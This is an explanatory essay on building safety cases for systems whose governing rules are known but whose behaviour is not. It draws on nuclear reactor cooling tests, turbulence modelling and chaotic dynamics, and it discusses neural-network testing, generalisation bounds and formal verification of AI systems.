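# Safety cases for systems whose rules are known but whose behaviour is not

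## Knowing a system's rules without knowing its behaviour

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence write them to justify building or operating machines that could kill many people if they failed. Since about 2024, governments and AI developers have been asking whether safety cases could also justify releasing advanced AI systems.

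Engineers who write safety cases often know most of the physical laws that govern a machine but cannot work out from them everything the machine will do. A system's rules determine how it changes from one step to the next. These rules are physical laws for a machine, and the architecture and training rule for a neural network, the kind of program behind present-day AI. A system's behaviour is what it does across all the conditions it will meet.

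Cooling accidents in nuclear reactors show that engineers can know a system's rules without knowing how it will behave. Radioactive decay continues to heat reactor fuel after shutdown, and if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, that heat can melt the core. Plants therefore have an emergency system that injects fresh water. In 1970, engineers knew the laws of heat and flow and had methods based on them for predicting the course of such an accident. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho staged one on Semiscale, a small, electrically heated rig with a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the hot water escape and injected the emergency water. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core, according to the history published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

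*Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (Olson, 1972) describes three further experiments done to find the cause of this result, which nobody had expected. For the first eight to ten seconds of injection, steam rushing back through the core swept most of the incoming water out of the break. As the steam slackened, water collected at the bottom of the vessel until it blocked the steam's path to the break. Pressure then repeatedly built up and released, and this chugging apparently ended up expelling nearly all the water. The pool never weighed more than about 75 pounds, too little to reach the bottom of the core. The metal around the heater pins went through about the same temperatures as in a comparison run with no emergency water at all. Experts already knew the physical laws governing every step of this sequence.

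Olson warned that the rig differed so much from a large reactor that extrapolating directly from one to the other would be invalid, and the NRC calls the results hardly conclusive. But the tests did undermine the methods of prediction. Engineers had built Semiscale for validation, which means checking how well a model represents reality for its intended use by comparing it with measurements, and the predictions had matched the measurements poorly. Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests* records that engineers then lowered their estimates of the safety margins. A margin is the distance between the expected operating value of a quantity, such as fuel temperature, and the value at which the system fails.

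Reactor specialists still describe their position in similar terms. In *Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty Approach in Nuclear Reactor Safety and Licensing*, D'Auria and Galassi compare the expert facing a power plant to a traveller who walks into a deserted city and recognises the buildings, cars and trains, but has no idea how to bring the place to life.

### Weather, turbulence and boiling water

Rules can fail to yield behaviour for different reasons, and what an engineer can do about it depends on the reason.

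The equations for moving air are well established, and a computer can step them forward from today's measurements to forecast the weather. The forecast is good for a few days. But the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning it amplifies small errors, so a slight misreading over the ocean today can shift the predicted position of a storm next week by hundreds of kilometres. Better equations would not fix this, because the error comes from the measurements. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of simulations with different starting conditions, parameters or models, and use the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty.

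The Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws to a fluid, govern turbulence, the irregular swirling of water in a fast pipe or of air behind a wing. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (Dehtyriov, MacArt and Sirignano, 2026) describes direct simulation as exact but says it takes a prohibitive amount of computation, since the computer must follow every eddy down to the smallest. Engineers usually want only averages, so they split each component of the velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, $u_i = U_i + u_i'$, and average the equations over time. For a typical engineering system, this reduces the computation by a factor of about ten billion.

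This saving leaves the averaged equations incomplete. The original equations contain products of velocities, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Each fluctuation averages to zero, but the product of two fluctuations generally does not. This leaves a term $\langle u_i' u_j' \rangle$, the Reynolds stress, that the averaged equations do not determine. Engineers supply it with a closure model, an approximate formula fitted to experiments that replaces physics too fine or too demanding to compute. The standard closure treats the eddies as if they made the fluid more viscous, and relates the stress to the local stretching and shearing of the mean flow by one number at each point. Real turbulent flow in a square duct has a weak circulation across the duct. The standard closure predicts exactly zero circulation, as Dehtyriov and colleagues point out, and more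 computing power would not correct this error.

The averaged equations lack the chaos and wide range of scales of the originals, as *Turbulence closure modeling with machine learning approaches* (2023) explains, but the modeller then has to represent physics more complicated than any single term in the original equations.

For boiling water, some of the rules are missing. TRACE, the US regulator's accident program, conserves mass, momentum and energy separately for the liquid and the vapour, which makes six equations. Those laws are well established, but much less is known about how liquid and vapour interact at the surface where they meet. *Application of the Modular Bayesian Approach for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) names poor understanding of that interaction as a major obstacle to modelling such systems. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical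 Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) describes another reactor program, CTF, which uses a map to classify the flow as small bubbles, slugs or mist, and a set of closure models for drag and heat transfer. If the program picks the wrong heat-transfer regime, it applies the wrong formula, which changes the predicted temperatures. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) points out that developers checked the formulas against particular experiments, so an analyst who applies them to a different plant no longer knows how accurate they are.

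"Fully specified physics" is therefore often an idealisation, and not only for accidents in large plants. Yao, Yee and Lien (2026), in *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification*, simulated a much simpler system, a single loop of pipe about nine metres high in an Italian laboratory, around which roughly a tonne of molten lead-bismuth circulates by its own buoyancy. The simulator conserves mass, momentum and energy, but the researchers still had to infer four numbers from the experiment: the error in the heater's power, the resistance of the pipework, the heat leaking into the room and the conductivity of a layer of powder in the heat exchanger. The experimenters also had no direct measurement of the flow, so they calculated it from an energy balance, with an estimated error of about 5 per cent either way. D'Auria and Galassi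 mention a similar gap in full-scale work, where the person running the program must supply the pressure losses at sudden changes in the pipe's shape, a choice that can hugely alter the prediction.

A reactor accident is hard to predict because some of its equations take too much computation to solve, some of its rules are guesses fitted to data, and nobody knows its starting state exactly.

### What people know about a neural network

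A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that encode, say, a picture or a sentence, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The results go on to the next layer. The plan of layers and connections is the network's architecture. Large networks have many billions of weights.

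Training sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients. Besides the architecture there is a dataset of examples and a task, which boils the network's errors on those examples down to a single number, the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Then there is the training rule, whose simplest form is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

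where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. In words: work out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Before the first step the weights need starting values, which the software draws at random, and the examples need an order. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices, so that another engineer can in principle repeat the run.

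A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text. When training ends, developers usually freeze the model, which means its weights no longer change in use.

Physicists had to infer their equations of motion from observation, but people wrote the equations of a neural network themselves and can record every weight and intermediate value at every step of training. Simon and colleagues conclude that complexity, not opacity, stands in the way of a theory.

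Complexity is enough to prevent us from knowing a network's behaviour even when we know its rules. The training rule refers only to the loss on the training examples and does not specify what the network will output for a new sentence. Training produces the final weights through a very large number of small steps, each depending on the ones before, and in practice the way to find the weights is to carry out the training. Anyone with the final weights and a suitable computer can work out the network's output for one chosen input. But the weights are unlabelled, and no known procedure turns billions of them into a reliable summary of what the network does on every input.

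A language model has too many possible inputs to test one by one. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different sequences of only 20 tokens, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Their calculation is about the replies a model might write, but the same count applies to the prompts it might receive.

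Theory helps neural network designers less than it helps designers in older branches of engineering. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on the physics of neural networks, contrasts these networks with combustion engines, which designers can simulate reliably using thermodynamics before paying for a prototype. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting how well an architecture will perform before they pay to train it. The comparison slightly overstates the case for engines, since fuel burns in turbulent gas and their designers also need closure models, but the difference is real. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, likewise judge that the success of deep learning has far outpaced the theory of how large networks learn and generalise.

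*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) lists several regularities that do hold: more computing tends to improve performance, a network retrained on new data loses much of what it had learned, and language models repeat pieces of their training text. Nguyen adds that such predictions typically apply only within closely related settings, whereas gravity accounts for both a stone's fall and the Moon's orbit.

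Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that a "mechanics" of learning is taking shape. If they are right, the theory would deal mainly in coarse statistics and aim more at accurate predictions of the average case than at firm bounds on the worst. It would help greatly in designing networks but less with safety, because researchers could accurately forecast a model's average error rate and still not know which rare prompt produces a dangerous answer.

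### Running a network and simulating a machine

In one respect, though, a person testing a neural network is much better off than a reactor engineer. A reactor simulation has model error, the difference between what its equations predict and what the real system does. A faster computer does not remove this error, because it does not change the closure models or the inferred numbers. Tests on a small rig do not remove it either, because results from a 9-inch core may not hold for a 144-inch core, and engineers will not break the main pipe of a working power station to check.

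A frozen network is a file of weights and some code. A tester can copy both and run the same network that the public will use. Nguyen attributes this to neural networks being software, whereas the physical sciences have to distinguish a material object from the mathematical model of it. When the tester enters a prompt, the reply is the network's actual reply, so the test is right about the case it covers. A reactor simulation, by contrast, relies on approximate formulas and can be wrong about the accident it simulates. The tester still does not know how the network behaves on inputs, or in circumstances, that nobody has tried.

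A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it often picks one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal show that this randomness is not a fundamental obstacle to running the model exactly. If an engineer fixes the weights, the input text, the method of picking, the stream of random numbers and the details of the arithmetic, the output is deterministic.

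Computers round after every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ slightly. The order in which long columns of numbers are added can vary between processors, and on a single processor it can vary with the number of requests being handled at once. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the texts from two runs then diverge. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 hardware and software configurations, even though the software always took the most probable token.

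Engineers can remove much of this variation, though doing so can slow the system down. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of the additions and obtained bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia processor from a network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of one language model, with throughput reduced by about 61.5 per cent. Changing the order of the additions would not, however, remove the model error from a reactor program.

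The input can also change without anyone noticing. The standard template for one of the models that Cooper and colleagues used inserts the current date into the prompt. When a series of tests ran over two calendar days, the model received different text on the second day. Outputs that would otherwise have agreed diverged on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts, a difference the researchers could easily have blamed on the hardware.

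A more serious limit lies outside the network. Many language models now work as agents, with a surrounding program that lets them call tools. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the model's output becomes an action, the action produces an observation, and the observation changes the model's next input. The observation depends on the state of a live database, a web page or a person, which can change even when the model's weights are frozen. A small difference in one reply can also lead to a different search, a different edit to a file, or a different decision about when to stop. Testers can make the whole loop repeat exactly by substituting recorded web pages and imitation tools, but these substitutes are a model of the outside world, so they reintroduce model error.

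The assumption that the network is frozen also needs checking. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. If it does, earlier tests describe a network that users no longer have.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Neither the reactor engineer nor the AI developer can derive safety from the rules, so each has to argue for it from evidence that covers only part of the system's behaviour. A safety case sets out that argument and evidence for others to examine. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, quotes the definition in Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard, under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and apply to a specific use of the system in a specific setting.

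Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claim, argument and evidence, as is common. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is what establishes facts, such as data or test results. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot break into a power company's network unaided. The evidence is that the model failed at every practice break-in the testers set. The argument is that the practice targets were easier than a real company's network, and that the testers did all they could to bring out the model's full ability, so a model that failed against the practice targets would also fail against a real one.

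A critic can undermine that case without disputing any test result, by showing that the practice targets were in some way harder than real ones or that the testers gave up early. Similarly, the Semiscale tests in 1971 weakened the reactor engineers' reason for believing that their calculations described a real pipe break, even though the calculations still gave the same answers.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) name two further components, which other accounts often include in the claim: the objective that the system must meet and the scope within which the case holds. They also assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. In an illustrative sketch, they count a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope allows for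 a year of expected improvement in the prompts and tools that users build around the model, and the developer must write a new case when that allowance runs out.

Lee and colleagues argue that AI breaks the assumptions behind older safety cases, in which engineers build to a precise specification, the same inputs give the same outputs, and analysts can identify the hazards in advance. The reactor history makes this contrast look too sharp. The emergency cooling system was engineered for a definite purpose, but in the tests the water still left through the break. Given the same inputs, a frozen network on well-controlled hardware behaves more consistently than boiling water. The contrast is stronger for hazards. The designers of the cooling system knew its purpose and which accident they feared, even though they misjudged how the accident would run. The developer of a general-purpose language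 model finds out what it can do only after training it, and so has to list the hazards while still discovering them.

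## What can be proved from the rules alone

A safety case would need no tests if its claims followed from the system's rules. Some useful claims do follow, even for systems whose detailed course nobody can predict. Take a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n).$$

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943. A second sequence starts from 0.300001, an error of one millionth. After ten steps the two sequences are at 0.0434 and 0.0430. After twenty they are at 0.942 and 0.033, and knowing one no longer helps anyone guess the other.

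On average the gap doubles at each step, so it grows about a thousandfold every ten steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would therefore extend the useful forecast by only about ten steps. In general, a small error $\delta_0$ in a chaotic system grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ measures how chaotic the system is. A forecast that can tolerate an error of $\Delta$ lasts for about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)$, so its length increases only logarithmically as measurements become more accurate.

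Yet the sequence never leaves the range from 0 to 1, because $4x(1-x)$ is never negative there and peaks at exactly 1 when $x$ is one half. If the system failed only when $x$ exceeded 1, this one-line argument would prove it safe. Mathematicians can also prove that, from almost any starting value, the sequence spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1. But if the system failed when $x$ was below 0.1 at step 1,000, no realistic measurement of the starting value would be precise enough to show whether it would fail.

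Engineers mostly want averages, so turbulence might seem to fall on the easy side of this line. But any attempt to derive the Reynolds stress, the term that the averaged equations leave open, leads to an endless chain. A one-line equation has the same defect. Suppose a quantity $u$ changes according to $du/dt = -u^2$, and average over many runs:

$$\frac{d\langle u\rangle}{dt} = -\langle u^2\rangle.$$

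This requires $\langle u^2\rangle$. Multiplying the original equation by $2u$ and averaging again gives

$$\frac{d\langle u^2\rangle}{dt} = -2\langle u^3\rangle,$$

which requires $\langle u^3\rangle$, whose own equation contains $\langle u^4\rangle$. In a fluid, the Reynolds stress has six independent components. Its exact equation contains averages of three velocities multiplied together, which have ten, and the equation for those contains products of four, which have fifteen. A closure model ends the chain by substituting a fitted formula at some point. The physics is known throughout, but each exact equation for an average needs another average.

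Until this autumn, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the full Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, such as a point where the velocity grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that singularities can form, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof has a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest and a vortex that spirals inwards, its core shrinking as it spins faster. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that a singularity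 can form without any outside force. That proof also has a Lean version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, has not yet awarded the prize, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends an unhurried evaluation.

Real water does not reach infinite speed. Well before that point, it would stop behaving as the smooth, incompressible fluid that the equations assume. The proofs use specially constructed flows and give no reason to think a pipe is more likely to break. But they do rule out a safety argument based on a theorem that every smooth starting condition leads to a smooth flow.

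### Fluids that compute

Some flows would be unpredictable even with perfect measurements. The argument uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If one existed, someone could write a program that applied it to the program's own text and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

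In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) built a universal Turing machine out of a steady flow without viscosity. A particle leaves a disk placed across the current, travels round a loop and crosses the disk again at a different point. The researchers encoded the machine's tape in the position of that point and shaped the flow so that repeated circuits carry out the machine's steps. The particle enters a certain region if and only if the computation halts with a given result. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether a particle will ever reach the corresponding region, even though the flow's laws and the starting point are known exactly.

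*Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to fluids with viscosity. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) covers flows that change over time, where both the path of one particle and the fate of the whole flow can be undecidable.

Unlike flow in an ordinary pipe, the flows of Cardona and colleagues exist in a closed, curved space whose geometry the researchers chose for the purpose. Dyhr and colleagues also have to deform the geometry, generally by a large amount. In ordinary flat space, the known steady examples have infinite energy, according to *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024). The computation is also fragile, because it stores information in ever finer details of a particle's position. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved in *Noise vs computational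 intractability in dynamics* (2012) that even a little random noise destroys a system's ability to act as a universal machine and makes its long-run statistics computable, although noise makes the near-term state harder to predict. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends the computability result to systems with infinitely many dimensions.

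Chaos and missing closures give engineers far more trouble than the halting problem does. Every real fluid is noisy, and undecidability concerns what happens over unlimited time, while a reactor accident lasts hours or days.

### Behaviour that only simulation reveals

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a more general account of such systems in his 1997 paper *Weak Emergence*. He called a large-scale property weakly emergent if it follows from a system's small-scale rules and outside conditions but can be derived from them only by simulating the system step by step.

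Bedau's examples include the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, spreads and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into fixed shapes, blinking shapes and a few small patterns that move away for ever. People found that number by running the rules rather than by inspecting them.

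The rules of an emergent system can be enough to prove some facts about its behaviour. In the Game of Life, a cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, so no disturbance can travel faster than one cell per step. No pattern can affect a cell 100 squares away in fewer than 100 steps. The proof of this bound takes one sentence, even though the Game of Life can run any program and its long-run future is therefore undecidable.

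Weak emergence therefore belongs to particular properties, not to whole systems. It is also hard to establish, because Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exists, and not having found one does not prove that. As a result, some failures will show up only when somebody runs the system or a faithful copy of it, preferably where the failure does no harm. A designer can rule out other failures beforehand by choosing rules that make a bound easy to prove.

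### The same training rule can learn sense or nonsense

One can try to derive a neural network's behaviour from the architecture and training rule, which would cover any network that training produces, or from the finished weights of a particular network.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little the architecture and training rule determine by themselves. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. Then they replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "cat", and trained the same architectures again with the same settings.

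One network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on its 50,000 training pictures, whether their labels were true or random. On new pictures, the version trained on true labels was right 85.75 per cent of the time, while the version trained on random labels scored 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten classes. It had memorised the random labels, which took only a small multiple of the usual training time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories. Networks could even fit pictures made of pure noise.

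Any guarantee that depends only on the architecture, the number of weights and the training settings must hold for both versions. One version performs no better than chance on new pictures, so no such guarantee can ensure good performance on them.

The classical theory of learning offered guarantees of this kind, known as generalisation bounds. The simplest one counts networks. If an architecture can produce $N$ different networks, and the designer draws $n$ training examples at random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of those networks satisfies

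$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The true error is the error rate on new examples from the same source. If each of the 1,649,402 weights takes up 32 bits, then $N = 2^{52{,}780{,}864}$. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 19. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful about this network. To shrink the term to 0.1, the designer would need a family of networks small enough to specify any member in 180 bytes, roughly one long sentence of text.

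Researchers have since obtained better bounds by measuring the trained network instead of its architecture. If a network still works after heavy compression, it belongs to a much smaller family, and $\ln N$ falls. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed informative bounds in 2017 for small networks that classify handwritten digits, and in 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues did so for language models with up to 70 billion weights. Computing these bounds requires a trained network, so they do not follow from the rules alone. They also describe average performance on material from the same source as the training data, and a malicious user's prompts are not a random sample from that source.

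*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates an older, still unsolved puzzle about why a training procedure generalises well even though the networks it can reach do not form a simple family. Many researchers suspect that training favours simple functions when the data permit them. Simon and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether training minimises any precise measure of complexity.

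Their list of progress does include derivations from the training rule. For networks without the nonlinear step, certain combinations of the weights stay constant throughout training, much as energy does in mechanics. The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. Each tiny training step changes $a$ by some multiple of $b$, and $b$ by the same multiple of $a$, so $a^2$ and $b^2$ change by equal amounts and $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. Suppose the weights start at $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, and the product that fits the data is 56. We can tell without running the training that it must end at $a = 8$ and $b = 7$, because $64 - 49 = 16 - 1$.

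Even here the answer depends on the number 56, which comes from the data. Nonlinear networks have similar conserved quantities, but these change slightly in ordinary training, which takes finite steps on random batches of examples. Simon and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Cohen and colleagues, who found a smooth equation that closely tracks the whole course of training in realistic networks, as long as every step uses the full dataset. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of large language models to take considerable effort and time. Interpretability researchers instead look for mechanisms in the weights of trained models.

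### Bounding the output of a small network

More can be proved from the finished weights. A frozen network applied once to one input performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. It has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer with enough time could answer every question about its outputs. Formal verification aims to find the answer by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once, without trying each one. But the halting problem applies to agents that can write programs and have unlimited memory, so no single procedure can decide for every such agent whether it will ever delete a given file.

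Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output $y$, which tells a machine to keep going whenever $y$ is positive:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.8), \qquad y = h_1 - 3h_2 + 0.1.$$

At $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.3$ the output $y$ is 0.8. Each sensor may be off by up to 0.1, so the engineer wants to prove that $y$ stays positive for every $x_1$ from 0.4 to 0.6 and every $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0.4.

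The cheapest method passes the ranges through the layers. The quantity $2x_1 - x_2$ is smallest when $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, which gives $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, and largest at $1.2 - 0.2 = 1.0$. So $h_1$ lies between 0.4 and 1.0. The quantity $x_1 + x_2 - 0.8$ runs from $-0.2$ to $0.2$, and replacing negative values with zero leaves $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2. The output is smallest when $h_1$ is low and $h_2$ is high:

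$$y \ge 0.4 - 3(0.2) + 0.1 = -0.1.$$

The proof fails even though the network has not failed, because the bound combines values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that cannot occur together. The low value of $h_1$ requires $x_1 = 0.4$, while the high value of $h_2$ requires $x_1 = 0.6$.

A more careful method splits the problem according to whether the second unit is on or off. When it is off, $y = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.1$, which is never less than 0.5 in the permitted range. When it is on, $y = 2.5 - x_1 - 4x_2$, which has a minimum of 0.3 at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$. These two cases cover every permitted input, so the engineer has proved that the output is always at least 0.3.

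One uncertain unit gave two cases, but 300 uncertain units could give $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Practical verifiers therefore combine quick bounds with selective splitting of the units that matter most.

Engineers often ask instead how large a disturbance the network can tolerate. A certified robustness radius is a distance $r$ for which it has been proved that no change to the input smaller than $r$ will alter the network's decision. In the example, suppose each sensor can be wrong by up to $r$. The quick method gives $y \ge 0.8 - 9r$, which certifies a radius of about 0.089. Splitting gives $y \ge 0.8 - 5r$, which raises the radius to 0.16, and the output does reach zero at that distance. The certified radius depends on both the network and the method of proof, so a small one may mean that the network is fragile or only that the proof is crude.

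### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published *Reluplex*, which verified part of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Its designers compressed the table into 45 networks of 300 hidden units each, which together needed less than three megabytes. Each network took in the distance, bearing, heading and speeds of two aircraft and scored five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

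The researchers wrote down ten properties. One was that the system must not report the drone clear of conflict if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their program proved this for 42 of the networks, over whole ranges of distances and speeds rather than only at test points. For another property it found a counterexample, a situation in which one network gave advice it should not have. The researchers also proved that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, so in the worst cases the time needed probably grows exponentially with the network's size.

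Verifiers have since handled much bigger networks. The 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verification programs, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. However, as in most benchmark problems, the task was only to prove that very small changes to individual pictures would not change their labels.

A different technique, randomised smoothing, works on classifiers of almost any size because it never looks inside them. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a program adds random noise to a picture many thousands of times, runs the classifier on each copy and takes a majority vote. If one label wins often enough, the voting classifier cannot change its answer within a radius of

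$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the vote for the winner and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With noise of strength 0.5 and a vote of 84 per cent to 16, the radius is about 0.5. Because the program estimates the shares from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

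Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49 per cent of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5, and in 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71 per cent. But the radius limits the combined change to all the pixels. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, a change of 0.5 is about a third of one brightness level out of 255 in each colour of each pixel. The guarantee does not cover a picture taken in fog or from another angle.

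The limitation is more obvious with text. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", while a complete rewrite may preserve the meaning. A language model should respond to the first change and ignore the second, but no simple measure of distance between strings separates the two.

A proof about a network's weights may also fail to hold on the computer that runs the network, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to construct altered pictures that networks misclassified, even though a verifier had declared the networks safe from those alterations. Engineers can model the rounding too, but this makes the proof harder.

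### Proofs as a condition for advanced AI

Some researchers want to make proof the standard for the most powerful systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, set out an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The researchers argue that tests cover only the situations somebody tried, and that a capable system will meet others.

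The effort involved, until recently the obvious objection to formal proof, is now a much weaker one. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 88 hours and that the formal check took another 17. The same November post by Tao describes an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that an AI model generated entirely in Lean, before any human had extracted its strategy. Someone who only wants assurance can accept such a proof without following it, if the checker is sound and the formal statement means what people think it means.

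The second condition is hard to meet, even in mathematics. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof it was meant to verify, though the formal theorem can be true even if he is right. He also shows that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem. The Navier–Stokes question at least had a careful statement that experts had studied since 2000, whereas nobody has a comparable statement of "this model will not help anyone to make a poison". The same paragraph of chemistry may help a poisoner or a doctor, depending on who reads it and what they already know. A developer could train a second network to classify text as harmful or harmless, and prove that the first never produces text that the second classifies as harmful,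 but that proof would inherit every mistake of the second network.

ACAS Xu had clear properties, but they concerned the scores that a network assigns. Whether the drone will collide also depends on wind, sensors, the drone's response and the other pilot, none of which are in the network's weights. Andrew Dickson makes the general point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only through a model of it. For example, in 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, and later proofs showed that it keeps programs from reading one another's data. Those proofs left out timing, so they remained true but did not cover Spectre, an attack revealed in 2018 that steals data by measuring how long a processor takes to do things.

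Proponents have good answers to part of this. They would begin with tasks that have clear limits, such as keeping the voltages in a power grid within bounds, and do not propose to specify all of human morality. They also do not need to verify a giant network from the inside. The network can produce a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program can check the proof and block any plan that lacks one. This looks like the most promising use of formal methods for tasks with clear limits, but it offers much less for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

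They also reply that a world model can be cautious without being exact. A designer who does not know how fast a pilot will react can let the delay take any value from 1 to 10 seconds and require a plan that works for all of them. However, fewer plans work for a wider range of delays. If two aircraft close at 400 metres per second, allowing for a 10-second delay instead of a 1-second delay requires 3.6 kilometres more warning distance, and in crowded airspace there may be no plan that can be proved safe. Lowering the maximum delay to 3 seconds makes a plan possible again, but the proof then no longer covers a pilot who takes 5. The designer can only find out which range to use by measuring how fast real pilots react.

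## Where a model checked against experiment can be trusted

An experiment shows how a system behaved under the conditions tested. Engineers nearly always want to know about other conditions, such as a higher speed, a heavier load or a slightly altered design, and they use a model to predict the system's behaviour there from the experimental results.

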